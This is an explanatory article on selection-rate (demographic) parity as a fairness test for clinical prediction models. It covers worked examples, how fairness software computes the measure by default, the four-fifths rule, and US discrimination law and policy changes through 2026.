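# Selection-rate parity as a fairness test for clinical prediction models

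## Clinical prediction models, decision thresholds and patient groups

Selection-rate parity is a fairness test for procedures that select some people from a larger pool. In medicine it applies to models that mark patients for a scan, a referral or a place in a care programme. A model passes if it marks the same share of patients in every group, for example the same share of women as of men. Statisticians and computer scientists also call the test demographic parity, statistical parity or independence. The shares are simple to calculate, but an unequal result is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on what the model predicts, what happens to the patients it marks, how often it is right, and how the groups are defined.

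### What a prediction model takes in and puts out

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates the probability of a health outcome from facts about a patient. Some models use a few facts, such as age, sex and temperature, while others use hundreds of entries in an electronic health record. Developers fit the model to the records of earlier patients whose outcomes they know, so the probability for a new patient reflects how often the outcome occurred among earlier patients who resembled that person. As a result, Paulus and Kent (2020) point out in *Predictably unequal*, nobody can measure one person's risk the way a nurse measures blood pressure. Two models that compare patients on different facts can give the same person very different risks.

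A diagnostic model estimates the probability that a patient has a condition now, while a prognostic model estimates the probability that a patient will develop an outcome over a stated period (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026, *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*). ADNEX, a diagnostic model, estimates the probability before surgery that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The Kidney Failure Risk Equation is a prognostic model that doctors use to decide which patients should see a kidney specialist first (*Towards Fair Predictions*, 2026). Doctors can usually check a diagnostic prediction fairly soon, in a laboratory or an operating theatre. Checking a prognostic prediction can take years, and treatment in the meantime may prevent the predicted outcome.

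Both types of model depend on complete inputs. QRISK3, a prognostic model for heart disease and stroke, can overestimate risk when the user leaves fields blank, according to NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that patients from low-income backgrounds have more missing measurements in their medical records. Gaps in one group's records can therefore distort that group's predicted risks.

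### One patient, from risk to action

A fourteen-month-old girl who arrives at an emergency department with a fever and no obvious cause may have a urinary tract infection. To find out quickly, staff need a urine sample, and because she is too young to give one on request, they have to pass a catheter into her bladder, which is uncomfortable. UTICalc, a calculator described in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026), helps doctors decide whether to do so. The 2022 version uses six yes-or-no facts: whether the child is under twelve months, is a girl or an uncircumcised boy, has a fever above 39°C, has had the fever for 48 hours or more, has no other apparent source of fever, and has had a urinary infection before.

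Suppose the model predicts a 4% risk for this girl. UTICalc recommends a catheter at a risk of 2% or higher, so it recommends one for her. The 2% is the decision threshold, the predicted risk at which the model triggers an action, and a patient at or above it is "flagged". Staff take the sample and enter the laboratory results into a second model, which has a threshold of 5% for antibiotics. If the second model predicts a risk of 1%, UTICalc does not recommend antibiotics.

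The flag is not a diagnosis. At a risk of 4%, about 96 out of 100 children like her have no infection, but the model flags them because its designers judged a missed infection to be much worse than an unnecessary catheter. The flag also doesn't show how high the risk is, so a child at 2% and a child at 40% get the same recommendation. The doctor is free to ignore the flag. Where places are limited, as in a care programme, a hospital may instead rank patients by risk and take those at the top, so the threshold is a position in the ranking.

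### Favourable and burdensome actions

Patients have more reason to welcome being flagged for a care programme than for a catheter. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, describe SendOff, a Stanford Health Care tool that predicts which patients will be back in hospital within 30 days of discharge. It is meant to help staff choose whom to offer a programme that eases the move from hospital to home. Offering a place is a favourable action because patients generally want one and the programme could help more people than it has room for. Paulus and Kent call predictions used this way "positively polar", because the patient has an interest in a high score. They call predictions "negatively polar" when a high score brings something punitive or coercive, such as involuntary commitment, screening for child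 abuse or quarantine.

Many medical decisions fit neither description. A biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for examination, is burdensome, but a man with an aggressive prostate cancer is worse off without one. *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* (Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations from a panel of 14 experts, uses the prostate biopsy as its example of a "non-polar" decision. A prediction that is too high or too low can hurt the patient, whose main interest is in an accurate one.

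Flagging a high share of a group's patients can be good or bad for the group, depending on what the flag leads to. In a care programme, more patients get help. With catheters or biopsies, more patients undergo discomfort and, if the model predicts well, more disease is found in time. In quarantine, more people are confined.

Removing race from UTICalc had mixed results. The first version, from 2018, used race (Black or nonblack) as an input, and the 2022 version did not. Anderson and colleagues compared the two. Of 112 Black children, 27 gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one. Of 180 nonblack children, 8 gained a recommendation and 35 lost one. The gap between the two groups in the share of infections caught narrowed. When the researchers weighed the likely consequences of the decisions, they found no significant change, either overall or in the gap between groups. However,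 they based the value of each outcome on what an insurer or patient might pay, so the calculation includes a child's discomfort only to the extent that it has a monetary value.

### The two-by-two table

Once doctors know which patients had the outcome, each patient falls into one of four categories. Paulus and Kent give an example with 100 patients, 20 of whom have the outcome.

| | Has the outcome | Does not have the outcome | Total |
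|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 64 | 68 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Of the 32 patients the model flagged, 16 have the outcome (true positives) and 16 do not (false positives). Of the 68 it did not flag, 4 have the outcome (false negatives) and 64 do not (true negatives).

Dividing numbers in the table gives four measures. The right-hand column below gives the same measures for real patients. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tested the ADNEX model on 894 women with ovarian tumours. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour, and missed 20 malignant tumours.

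| Measure | Calculation | 100 patients | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | patients with the outcome ÷ all patients | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% | 434 ÷ 894 = 49% |
| Sensitivity | flagged patients with the outcome ÷ all patients with the outcome | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% | 414 ÷ 434 = 95% |
| False positive rate | flagged patients without the outcome ÷ all patients without the outcome | 16 ÷ 80 = 20% | 164 ÷ 460 = 36% |
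| Positive predictive value | flagged patients with the outcome ÷ all flagged patients | 16 ÷ 32 = 50% | 414 ÷ 578 = 72% |

Fairness researchers often call prevalence the base rate. Sensitivity and positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both have the same numerator, which here is the 16 flagged patients who have the disease. Sensitivity divides it by the number of patients who have the disease, which nobody knows on the day of the prediction. Positive predictive value divides it by the number of flagged patients, which gives the probability that a flagged patient has the disease, and this is what such a patient would want to know. The false positive rate is easy to misread as the share of flags that are false alarms, but it is the share of patients without the disease who are flagged. In the example, that rate is 20%, while half of the flags are false alarms.

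Prevalence strongly affects the proportion of flags that are false alarms. About 7% of feverish children under two who come to emergency departments have a urinary tract infection, according to Anderson and colleagues, and the 2022 version of UTICalc has a sensitivity of about 96% and a false positive rate of about 65%. Out of 1,000 such children, it would flag about 67 of the 70 with an infection and about 605 of the 930 without one, so only about one in ten flagged children would have an infection. This is expected of a screening test designed to miss almost no infections.

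The two-by-two table cannot show whether the predicted risks are accurate, because the threshold has turned each risk into a yes or a no. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk will have the outcome. A rough check is to add up the predicted risks of all 100 patients in the example and see whether they come to about 20, the number who had the outcome. A model can pass this check while overestimating risk for healthier patients and underestimating it for sicker ones, so a proper check compares predictions with outcomes at each level of risk.

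ADNEX failed even the rough check in the 894 women, who had 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted. Such an underestimate puts some patients below the threshold who belong above it. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the predictions, sensitivity rose, but so did the false positive rate. If a model underestimates risk in only one group, it will flag too few patients in that group.

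### Protected groups and clinical subgroups

A protected group shares a trait such as race, sex or age, usually one on which the law forbids discrimination. Gao and colleagues report that health studies also use disability, marital status, national origin and socioeconomic status. The relevant traits vary by country. For example, caste may be critical in South Asia but is absent from American frameworks.

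Patients in a clinical subgroup share a medical fact, such as disease severity, dialysis treatment or a stay in a particular hospital unit. Every patient belongs to both demographic and clinical groups, and a model can look fair across one type but not the other. Mahamadou and colleagues cite an evaluation of a breast cancer screening system that US regulators had cleared. Its performance was fair across race, ethnicity and age, but it did worse for certain subgroups defined by imaging and pathology findings.

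Comparing groups requires records of who belongs to each one, and records of race and ethnicity are often poor. Ladin and colleagues describe asking the patient as the usual gold standard, but clinics do this inconsistently. The researchers recommend that developers define race the same way when building and applying a model, with standard categories such as those the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets for federal data.

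Those categories are also changing. OMB (2024) combined the separate questions on race and ethnicity into one, encouraged people to choose all the answers that apply, and added a Middle Eastern or North African category. OMB (2025) kept these rules but moved the deadlines. Agencies now have until 28 September 2029 to make their data collections comply, according to the law firm Ogletree, and OMB (2026) gave them until March 2027 to submit their plans. Old and new categories will therefore coexist for some years, and the same patient could count as white in one dataset and as Middle Eastern in another.

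When records lack race, researchers sometimes estimate it from census data, but that source is also in doubt. *Proposed Changes to Demographic Data Collection in the Census* (2026), a brief from the American health policy organisation KFF, reports that a rule the US government proposed in September 2026 would stop the census from collecting race and ethnicity.

Researchers also introduce inconsistencies. An earlier study cited by Mahamadou and colleagues found 14 racial classification schemes in 60 papers on algorithmic fairness. None of the schemes matched the census standards, and some had only two categories, white and non-white. Another study found that small changes in definition can double a measured disparity. Data on sex and gender have similar problems. Gao and colleagues note that staff often record gender identity without adequate training.

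Mahamadou and colleagues reviewed 73 healthcare AI studies from 2020 to 2024 that assessed fairness between groups. Sixty-six (90%) used demographic groups, mostly sex (49 studies), race or ethnicity (47) and age (26). Fourteen (19%) used socioeconomic groups, such as type of insurance, income or education. Ten (14%) used clinical subgroups, and four (5%) compared hospitals or types of scanner. Some studies used more than one type of group. No study compared patients with and without a disability, although many legal frameworks protect disability. The review searched a single database and required the phrase "bias mitigation", so its sample probably leans towards studies that set out to correct a bias and is less informative about routine model validation.

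The same researchers also interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three tools at Stanford, including SendOff, and asked who might be harmed. The interviewees named eleven groups, most of them clinical or socioeconomic, such as patients on dialysis, patients on blood thinners and patients without stable housing. For SendOff, a clinician and a group of patients named people with limited English, who may struggle with discharge instructions. None of the 73 studies had compared that group. Routine records do not reliably capture English proficiency, and without that information a hospital cannot work out what share of those patients its model flags.

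## How selection rates are computed and compared between groups

The share of a group's patients that a model flags is the group's selection rate. In symbols:

selection rate = P(flagged | group)

Gao and colleagues write selection-rate parity as P(D = 1 | A = a₀) = P(D = 1 | A = a₁) for every pair of groups a₀ and a₁. Here A is the patient's group, and D is 1 for a flagged patient and 0 for anyone else. The vertical bar means "given", so each side is the probability that the model flags a patient, given the patient's group.

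Calculating selection rates doesn't require patient outcomes, so a hospital can do it in its first week with a prognostic model, long before it can measure the model's sensitivity. But a model could flag the wrong patients in every group and still pass the parity test.

### An example with 10,000 patients

Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate the risk that a patient has a disease, and doctors order a scan for everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or higher. The model has scored 8,000 patients in group A and 2,000 in group B. To keep the counting simple, it predicts only four different risks. It is well calibrated in both groups.

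| Predicted risk | Patients in A | Patients in B | Flagged at 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4,800 | 800 | No |
| 8% | 2,000 | 500 | No |
| 20% | 800 | 400 | Yes |
| 40% | 400 | 300 | Yes |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | |

The model flags 800 + 400 = 1,200 of the 8,000 patients in A, a selection rate of 15%. In B it flags 400 + 300 = 700 of 2,000 patients, or 35%. The selection-rate difference is 20 percentage points, and the selection-rate ratio, the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.43. Parity would be a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. The hospital used the same threshold for everyone, so the rates differ because a larger share of B's patients have high predicted risks.

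When many patients share the same risk, it matters whether the threshold rule includes patients exactly at the threshold. The doctors in this example scan patients whose risk is at or above the threshold, while Gao and colleagues describe a model that flags patients whose score is above it. At a threshold of 10%, both rules select the same patients, because nobody has a risk of exactly 10%. At a threshold of 20%, the first rule would select 1,900 patients and the second only 700.

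### Two quantities under one name

Machine learning researchers had taken up selection-rate parity by 2010. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), which describes an auditing toolkit of the same name, cites a 2010 paper by Calders and Verwer among the works that require a model to select the same fraction of every group. It calls this "parity on impact". It uses "statistical or demographic parity" to mean that every group makes up an equal fraction of the people selected, and for this it cites other papers, including one that Dwork and colleagues published in 2012.

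Of the 1,900 patients flagged in the example, 63% belong to A and 37% to B. To split the same number of scans equally, the hospital would have to scan 950 patients from each group, which is about 12% of A and 48% of B. Equal selection rates would instead mean scanning 19% of each group, or 1,520 patients from A and 380 from B. B would then receive 20% of the scans, the same as its share of the patients.

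Gao and colleagues use "statistical parity" to mean equal selection rates, and they cite the same 2012 paper. Readers of a published statistical parity figure therefore have to check whether the researchers divided by the number of patients in each group or by the total number of flagged patients.

Gao and colleagues also credit Dwork's paper with the early objection that a model can satisfy a test on group averages and still treat individuals within a group unfairly. For example, the hospital could equalise its rates by scanning the sickest patients in A and a random selection in B. Dwork and colleagues proposed a different standard, individual fairness, under which similar people should receive similar predictions.

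Medical researchers seldom use selection-rate parity, according to Gao and colleagues, because many diseases are more common in some groups than in others. One exception they describe is a study of heart failure patients that compared how often models classed patients from different ethnic groups as at high risk of a long hospital stay or death. The rates differed between groups, particularly in models that left out social factors.

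### Who belongs in the denominator

The denominator should include everyone the hospital considered for the action. According to the Aequitas documentation, users should supply data on that whole population and identify the people the model selected. If the hospital's list for group A also included 2,000 patients who had already had the scan and did not need another, counting them would lower A's rate from 15% to 12%, although the same 1,200 patients would still go for a scan.

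The next choice is whether to count patients, admissions or alerts. Suppose that in a group of 100 patients, 20 are admitted three times each and flagged every time, while the other 80 are admitted once and not flagged. The selection rate is 20% if the hospital counts patients, but 43% if it counts admissions (60 of 140). If a second group of 100 also has 20 flagged patients, but everyone is admitted only once, its rate is 20% either way, so the two groups have equal rates only when the hospital counts patients.

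A model that recalculates a patient's risk every hour can raise several alerts for the same person, so the number of alerts divided by the number of patients can exceed 1 and is not the share of patients flagged. A hospital can instead count a patient as flagged if the model raised at least one alert during the stay. However, patients who stay longer have more chances to cross the threshold, which tends to raise the rate in a group with long stays. Counting only alerts from a fixed period, such as the first 24 hours, removes most of that effect.

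The best unit to count is usually the one the action applies to. For example, a hospital should count patients if each patient can get one place in a care programme, but admissions if doctors decide about a scan at every admission.

Goodman‐Meza, Martinello and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs*, had language models read discharge summaries from the infectious diseases service of a Sydney hospital and mark the patients who injected drugs. To count each patient once, they kept only first admissions, dropping 141 readmissions from 998 hospital stays. That should leave 857 patients, but they report 859.

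Some patients have no score because their records lack an input that the model needs. Suppose group B contained 500 more patients like this, and group A none. B's selection rate would still be 35% among the 2,000 patients with a score, but 28% among all 2,500 if doctors sent none of the unscored patients for a scan. The standard definition counts only scored patients, so a hospital that uses it should also report what share of each group the model could score. Some models replace a missing input with a typical value. The patient then counts as scored, but the estimated risk may be wrong.

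Other patients have a score but no recorded group. Goodman‐Meza and colleagues left out four patients whose Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander status was unknown, too few to matter among 859. When more patients have no recorded group, the hospital can work out how much the missing information could change the result. Suppose the model had scored another 500 patients of unknown group and flagged 150 of them.

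The ratio would be highest, at 0.56, if all 150 flagged patients belonged to A and the other 350 to B, giving rates of 16.6% for A and 29.8% for B. It would be lowest, at 0.36, if the 150 belonged to B and the 350 to A, giving rates of 14.4% and 39.5%. Whichever groups the 500 patients belong to, the model would flag B's patients much more often.

### Difference or ratio

A difference and a ratio can point to opposite conclusions about the same two rates, especially when the action is rare. Suppose a model flags 2% of one group and 1% of another. The difference is one percentage point, which looks negligible and would pass a tolerance of, say, five points. The ratio is 0.5, well below the common tolerance of 0.8, which comes from American employment practice. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, use the same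 two figures as false positive rates, but their arithmetic holds for any rate. They prove that the two measures are connected:

1 − ratio = difference ÷ higher rate

For the 10,000 patients, the selection rates of 0.20 and 0.35 differ by 0.15, which is 43% of the higher rate, so their ratio is 0.57. Rates of 1% and 2% differ by one percentage point, which is half of the higher rate, so their ratio is 0.5. The lower the rates, the further a given difference moves the ratio away from 1.

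A ratio of at least 0.8 guarantees a difference of no more than 20 points, because the higher rate cannot exceed 100%. But a difference of 20 points or less can occur with any ratio, even 0. With a stricter tolerance for the difference, a common action can pass the ratio test but fail the difference test. For example, rates of 90% and 75% have a ratio of 0.83 but differ by 15 points.

Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing groups by the ratio of their rates unless there is a reason specific to the application to prefer the difference. They generated 1.5 million random models for each of several settings, using data on criminal defendants and on true and false political statements. For error rates, models with the same difference could have widely varying ratios. They also asked five teams that had used the difference in published work why they chose it, and all five said that earlier papers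 had used it.

The ratio is harder to justify in medicine, where the difference, multiplied by the group's size, gives the number of patients affected. In a group of 2,000, a difference of one percentage point is 20 patients, and a difference of 20 points is 400. It is safest to publish both groups' rates so that readers can calculate either measure.

Another weakness of the ratio is that it changes if researchers count the patients the model did not flag instead of those it did. In the example, the model left 85% of A and 65% of B unflagged. The difference is still 20 points, but the ratio is 0.76 instead of 0.43. If an action reaches 2% of one group and 1% of the other, the ratio is 0.50 for patients reached and 0.99 for patients not reached.

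Goodman‐Meza and colleagues appear to have accidentally reported the share of patients not flagged instead of the share flagged. Their table gives a "demographic parity" value of 0.579 for 76 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients and 0.883 for 779 non-Indigenous patients. The counts and error rates in the same table imply that the best model flagged about 32 of the 76 (42%) and about 91 of the 779 (12%). The printed values match the 58% and 88% it did not flag, and their values for sex and age also match the shares not flagged.

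As a result, they report a ratio of 0.656 and conclude that the model flagged Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients less often, but it flagged them more often, and the ratio of the selection rates is about 0.28. This is not surprising, since the human reviewer had found injecting drug use in the notes of 46% of these patients and 15% of the others. The mix-up had a larger effect on the comparison by age, where they report a ratio of 0.784 but the ratio of the selection rates is about 0.15.

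### Choosing the reference group

To compare selection rates as a ratio, researchers must choose which group's rate to divide by. If group A's ratio is 0.43 with group B as the reference, then B's ratio is 2.33 with A as the reference. Both ratios describe the same gap, but a rule that fails only ratios below 0.8 would fail the model at 0.43 and pass it at 2.33.

Smith, Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in a paper introducing the *fairmetrics* software package, trained a model on 700 intensive care patients with respiratory failure to predict death within 28 days. They tested it on the remaining patients in a dataset of 1,776. At a threshold of 41%, the model flagged 17% of women and 8% of men. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives 2.12, so a check for ratios below 0.8 would miss the difference. Dividing the men's rate by the women's gives 0.47, which the check would catch.

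A two-sided tolerance solves this problem. Saleiro and colleagues require the ratio to lie between τ and 1/τ (for example, 0.8 and 1.25), so the result for two groups is the same whichever one is the reference. The upper limit is especially important for burdensome actions such as quarantine, where the group with the higher rate suffers.

Saleiro and colleagues list three possible reference groups: the largest group, the group with the lowest value on the measure, and a group that society has historically favoured. The largest group may differ from one hospital to the next. If a second hospital used the same model and most of its patients belonged to group B, it could report a ratio of 0.43 where the first reported 2.33. If the reference is the group with the lowest selection rate, every ratio is 1 or higher, so a gap can only appear as a ratio above the upper limit. A historically favoured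 group stays the same across hospitals, but researchers have to decide which group that is, and the choice is clearer for race than for age.

### More than two groups

With three or more groups, there are several ratios to summarise. Suppose the hospital divides the same 10,000 patients by age.

| Age | Patients | Flagged | Selection rate | Ratio to largest group | Ratio to all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
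| Under 50 | 2,000 | 340 | 17% | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 50 to 69 | 5,000 | 900 | 18% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 70 and over | 3,000 | 660 | 22% | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,900 | 19% | | |

Every ratio in the table lies between 0.8 and 1.25, so the model passes when groups are compared with the largest group or with all patients. But dividing the lowest rate by the highest gives 17 ÷ 22 = 0.77, so the model fails that comparison. The choice of comparison would not matter if all the rates were equal. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to a free Python library, explains that equal rates across groups are equivalent to every group having the overall rate.

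Comparing the lowest rate with the highest needs no reference group and finds the widest gap. But when there are many groups, one is likely to have an extreme rate by chance, especially if it is small. Comparing each group with all patients gives a smaller gap, partly because every group is part of the total, and this effect is strongest for large groups. In the first example, A makes up 80% of the patients and pulls the overall rate of 19% towards its own 15%, so A's ratio to the total is 0.79 while its ratio to B is 0.43.

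Researchers can also compare only the lowest rate with that of a favoured group. Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues (2024) made both this comparison and the one between the lowest and highest rates in *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments*, a study of models that detected mental health conditions from recorded video interviews with 73 people. Their favoured groups were white people, men, people aged 40 or over and people with no more than 16 years of education.

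Comparing the lowest selection rate only with the favoured group's can miss a disparity. If a model flags 15% of the favoured group, 14% of a second group and 45% of a third, the lowest rate divided by the favoured group's is 0.93, which looks fair, but the lowest divided by the highest is 0.31. Missing the third group's high rate would be a serious failure in mental health, where clinicians diagnose psychotic disorders disproportionately often in African Americans, as Jiang and colleagues themselves point out.

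The analysis also excluded groups with fewer than five people, which removed two Hispanic participants, four of other races and two who identified as non-binary. A selection rate based on so few people would mean little, but without these groups, the results do not show how the models treat them.

### What the software computes by default

The result depends on the software's default settings. The table lists what three free tools would report for groups A and B, based on the formulas in their documentation.

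| Tool | Default comparison | Result for A and B | Default verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Highest rate minus lowest; lowest divided by highest | 0.20 and 0.43 | None |
| Aequitas | Each group's rate divided by that of the largest group | 1 for A, 2.33 for B | Unfair if outside 0.8 to 1.25 |
| fairmetrics | First group's rate minus the second's; first divided by second | −0.20 and 0.43, with the threshold set to 0.1 | Depends on whether the confidence interval for the difference excludes 0 |

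Fairlearn takes flags as its input, so the hospital has to apply its threshold first. The ratio can never exceed 1, which avoids the problem of the reference group, but a ratio of 0.43 does not show which group has the lower rate. Users can find that in the separate rates, which the library also provides. An optional setting compares each group with all patients and returns the widest gap. For A and B, that would be a difference of 16 points and a ratio of 0.54, both from group B. If a group has no patients, Fairlearn returns "not a number". To calculate conditional selection-rate parity, users can compare groups within levels of another factor, such as severity.

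Aequitas compares each group with the largest one by default, but the user can instead choose the group with the lowest value or name a reference group. It reports ratios, not differences. Its measures have the two meanings described by Saleiro and colleagues. "Impact Parity" compares selection rates, while "Statistical Parity" compares each group's share of all flagged patients. For group B, "Impact Parity" gives 2.33, but "Statistical Parity" gives 0.58 because the model flagged 700 patients in B and 1,200 in A. A user who looked only at the 0.58 would conclude that the model flags too few of B's patients, although it flags them at more than twice A's rate.

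The manual for another R package, fairness, could lead readers to make the same mistake. R-universe's *Algorithmic Fairness Metrics* credits Calders and Verwer with demographic parity but describes it as comparing the absolute number of people flagged in each group.

In Aequitas, a user enters a tolerance of 0.8 in the configuration file but 20% for the same tolerance in the web application. Aequitas' *Understanding Output* gives the web version's limits as 1 minus the entered value and the reciprocal of that result. Someone who entered 80% there would get limits of 0.2 and 5, and a ratio of 2.33 would pass as fair.

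The R package fairmetrics accepts exactly two groups, partly because, according to Smith and colleagues, there is no agreed way to assess fairness with more than two. The manual page for its parity function, *eval_stats_parity*, gives a default threshold of 0.5. That default would flag none of the 10,000 patients, whose highest risk is 40%. The difference in selection rates would be 0, which looks like perfect parity, and the ratio would be undefined (0 divided by 0). Many clinical thresholds are far below 50%, such as the 2% in UTICalc, so users have to set the value themselves.

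The function's code, in fairmetrics' *R/eval_stats_parity.R*, labels the two groups in alphabetical order. If the hospital renamed group A "Z", the difference for the same patients would change from −0.20 to 0.20, and the ratio from 0.43 to 2.33. The function's conclusion about parity depends on the confidence interval for the difference, and the code does not apply the 0.8 rule.

It also has a rounding setting, with a default of two decimal places. All ten ratios in the example that Smith and colleagues published match the ratios of the rounded rates, so the package seems to round the rates before dividing them. If a model flagged 1.4% of one group and 0.6% of another, both rates would become 0.01, and the package would report a ratio of 1 instead of 2.33. Users should increase the number of digits for rare actions.

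## The four-fifths rule, health law and reporting guidance

Aequitas's default tolerance of 0.8 comes from 1978 US hiring guidelines, which the US government is now trying to withdraw. US and EU laws on discrimination in health care set no tolerance, and neither does the main reporting guideline for prediction models. Someone who reports that a clinical model "fails" selection-rate parity has therefore usually chosen the tolerance themselves or accepted a software default.

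### A rule for hiring

In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required its workers to have a high-school education or pass an intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with doing the jobs well, and both shut out black workers disproportionately. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, according to *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The Supreme Court held that the effects were enough to make the requirements unlawful. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact.

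The four-fifths rule is one paragraph of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted in 1978. If a race, sex or ethnic group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. They generally do not regard a rate above four-fifths as such evidence (EEOC, 2024).

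Under the same paragraph, a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if a recruitment drive brought in an unusual mix of applicants. An employer that fails the rule can still defend the procedure by validating it, for example with data showing that it predicts job performance. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

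In the 10,000-patient example, group A's selection rate of 15% is well below 28%, which is four-fifths of group B's 35%. To pass, the hospital would have to scan at least 2,240 patients in A instead of 1,200. This comparison assumes that patients want the scan, as applicants want a job. If the model selected people for quarantine, the favourable outcome would be going unflagged, and B would be the disadvantaged group. The ratio of B's unflagged rate (65%) to A's (85%) is 0.76, just below the 0.8 needed to pass.

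### How the rule entered machine learning

Michael Feldman, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues brought the rule into computer science in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015). They defined disparate impact as a rate of favourable decisions in the minority group that is 80% or less of the majority's. To detect the risk of it before anyone builds a model, they tried to predict each person's group from the rest of the data. If the prediction is poor enough, no decision rule based on those data can produce a large disparity. If the prediction is good, they proposed altering the data until the groups look alike, while keeping each person's rank within their group. Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, describe one medical study that used this kind of alteration.

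Elizabeth Watkins, Michael McKenna and Jiahao Chen argue in *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact* (2022) that computer scientists took the four-fifths rule, one part of disparate impact law, out of its legal context and called the resulting ratio "disparate impact". Developers then built the ratio into popular fairness toolkits, where it looks like a legal standard. Matos and colleagues accept the criticism and describe the rule as neither necessary nor sufficient to capture disparate impact law.

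Under the Guidelines, a gap smaller than one-fifth can be unlawful and a larger one can be lawful. Under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, a worker must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, but the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt. A ratio of selection rates is relevant only to the worker's initial claim, and it does not establish what caused the disparity. In 1989 the Supreme Court rejected a case against an Alaskan salmon cannery that relied on the racial make-up of its different jobs, reasoning that allowing such cases would leave many employers little choice but to adopt quotas.

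Feldman and colleagues did acknowledge that the Supreme Court resists a rigid formula, and they adopted the 80% figure as a working definition. The ratio can still help pick out procedures that deserve a closer look, which is how the agencies used it. The criticism applies most strongly to software that labels a ratio of 0.79 unfair and one of 0.81 fair.

The four-fifths rule makes sense if employers would normally hire similar shares of each group, so that a large gap needs explaining. But in medicine, when a disease is more common in one group, a gap in scans or referrals may reflect good care.

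### Discrimination law in American health care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 prohibits discrimination in health programmes on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. (Gadhoumi and colleagues date it to August 2022, which is when the Department of Health and Human Services proposed new regulations under it.) The final regulations, from 2024, include a provision on "patient care decision support tools" (45 CFR 92.210), meaning any tool, automated or not, that a provider uses to support clinical decisions, including paper flowcharts and prediction models.

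As issued, the provision bars providers from discriminating through their use of these tools. It also gives them a continuing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs measuring race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The provision specifies no fairness metric or tolerance. It does not require a hospital to calculate selection rates, because the duty to search depends on a tool's inputs, not its results. UTICalc, the calculator for urinary infections in small children, would still be covered after its developers removed race, since it also uses the child's age and sex. A model that used only blood tests and earlier admissions would fall outside the duty to search, however unequal its selection rates. The general ban on discrimination would still apply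 to the hospital using it, but a hospital that never compares the rates may not notice a problem.

### US policy since 2025

Whether unequal results alone can break the law is now disputed in the United States. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). That December the Justice Department dropped disparate impact from its rules for federally funded programmes, according to Elletson's *DOJ Scrubs Disparate Impact From Enforcement Regulations* (2025).

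Those rules implement Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which the Justice Department now reads as banning only intentional discrimination. The change directly affects programmes that the department funds, while most federal money for hospitals comes from the health department. But Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so the same reading would weaken a claim against a hospital based only on unequal selection rates by race.

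In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid it. Its main example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that throwing out the results was discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact.

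In the Office's view, unequal results matter only as a sign of probable intent to discriminate, and an employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Most of its criticism of the Guidelines concerns the paperwork for validating a test, which includes 34 "essential" items for one type of study. The Office does not discuss the four-fifths rule, and it accepts statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination. If its argument were applied to hospitals, setting a different threshold for each race would be legally riskier than leaving the selection rates unequal.

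National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not change Title VII or end private or state-law claims. Former leaders of the EEOC have called it a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). An employer who relied on the opinion could still lose a private lawsuit.

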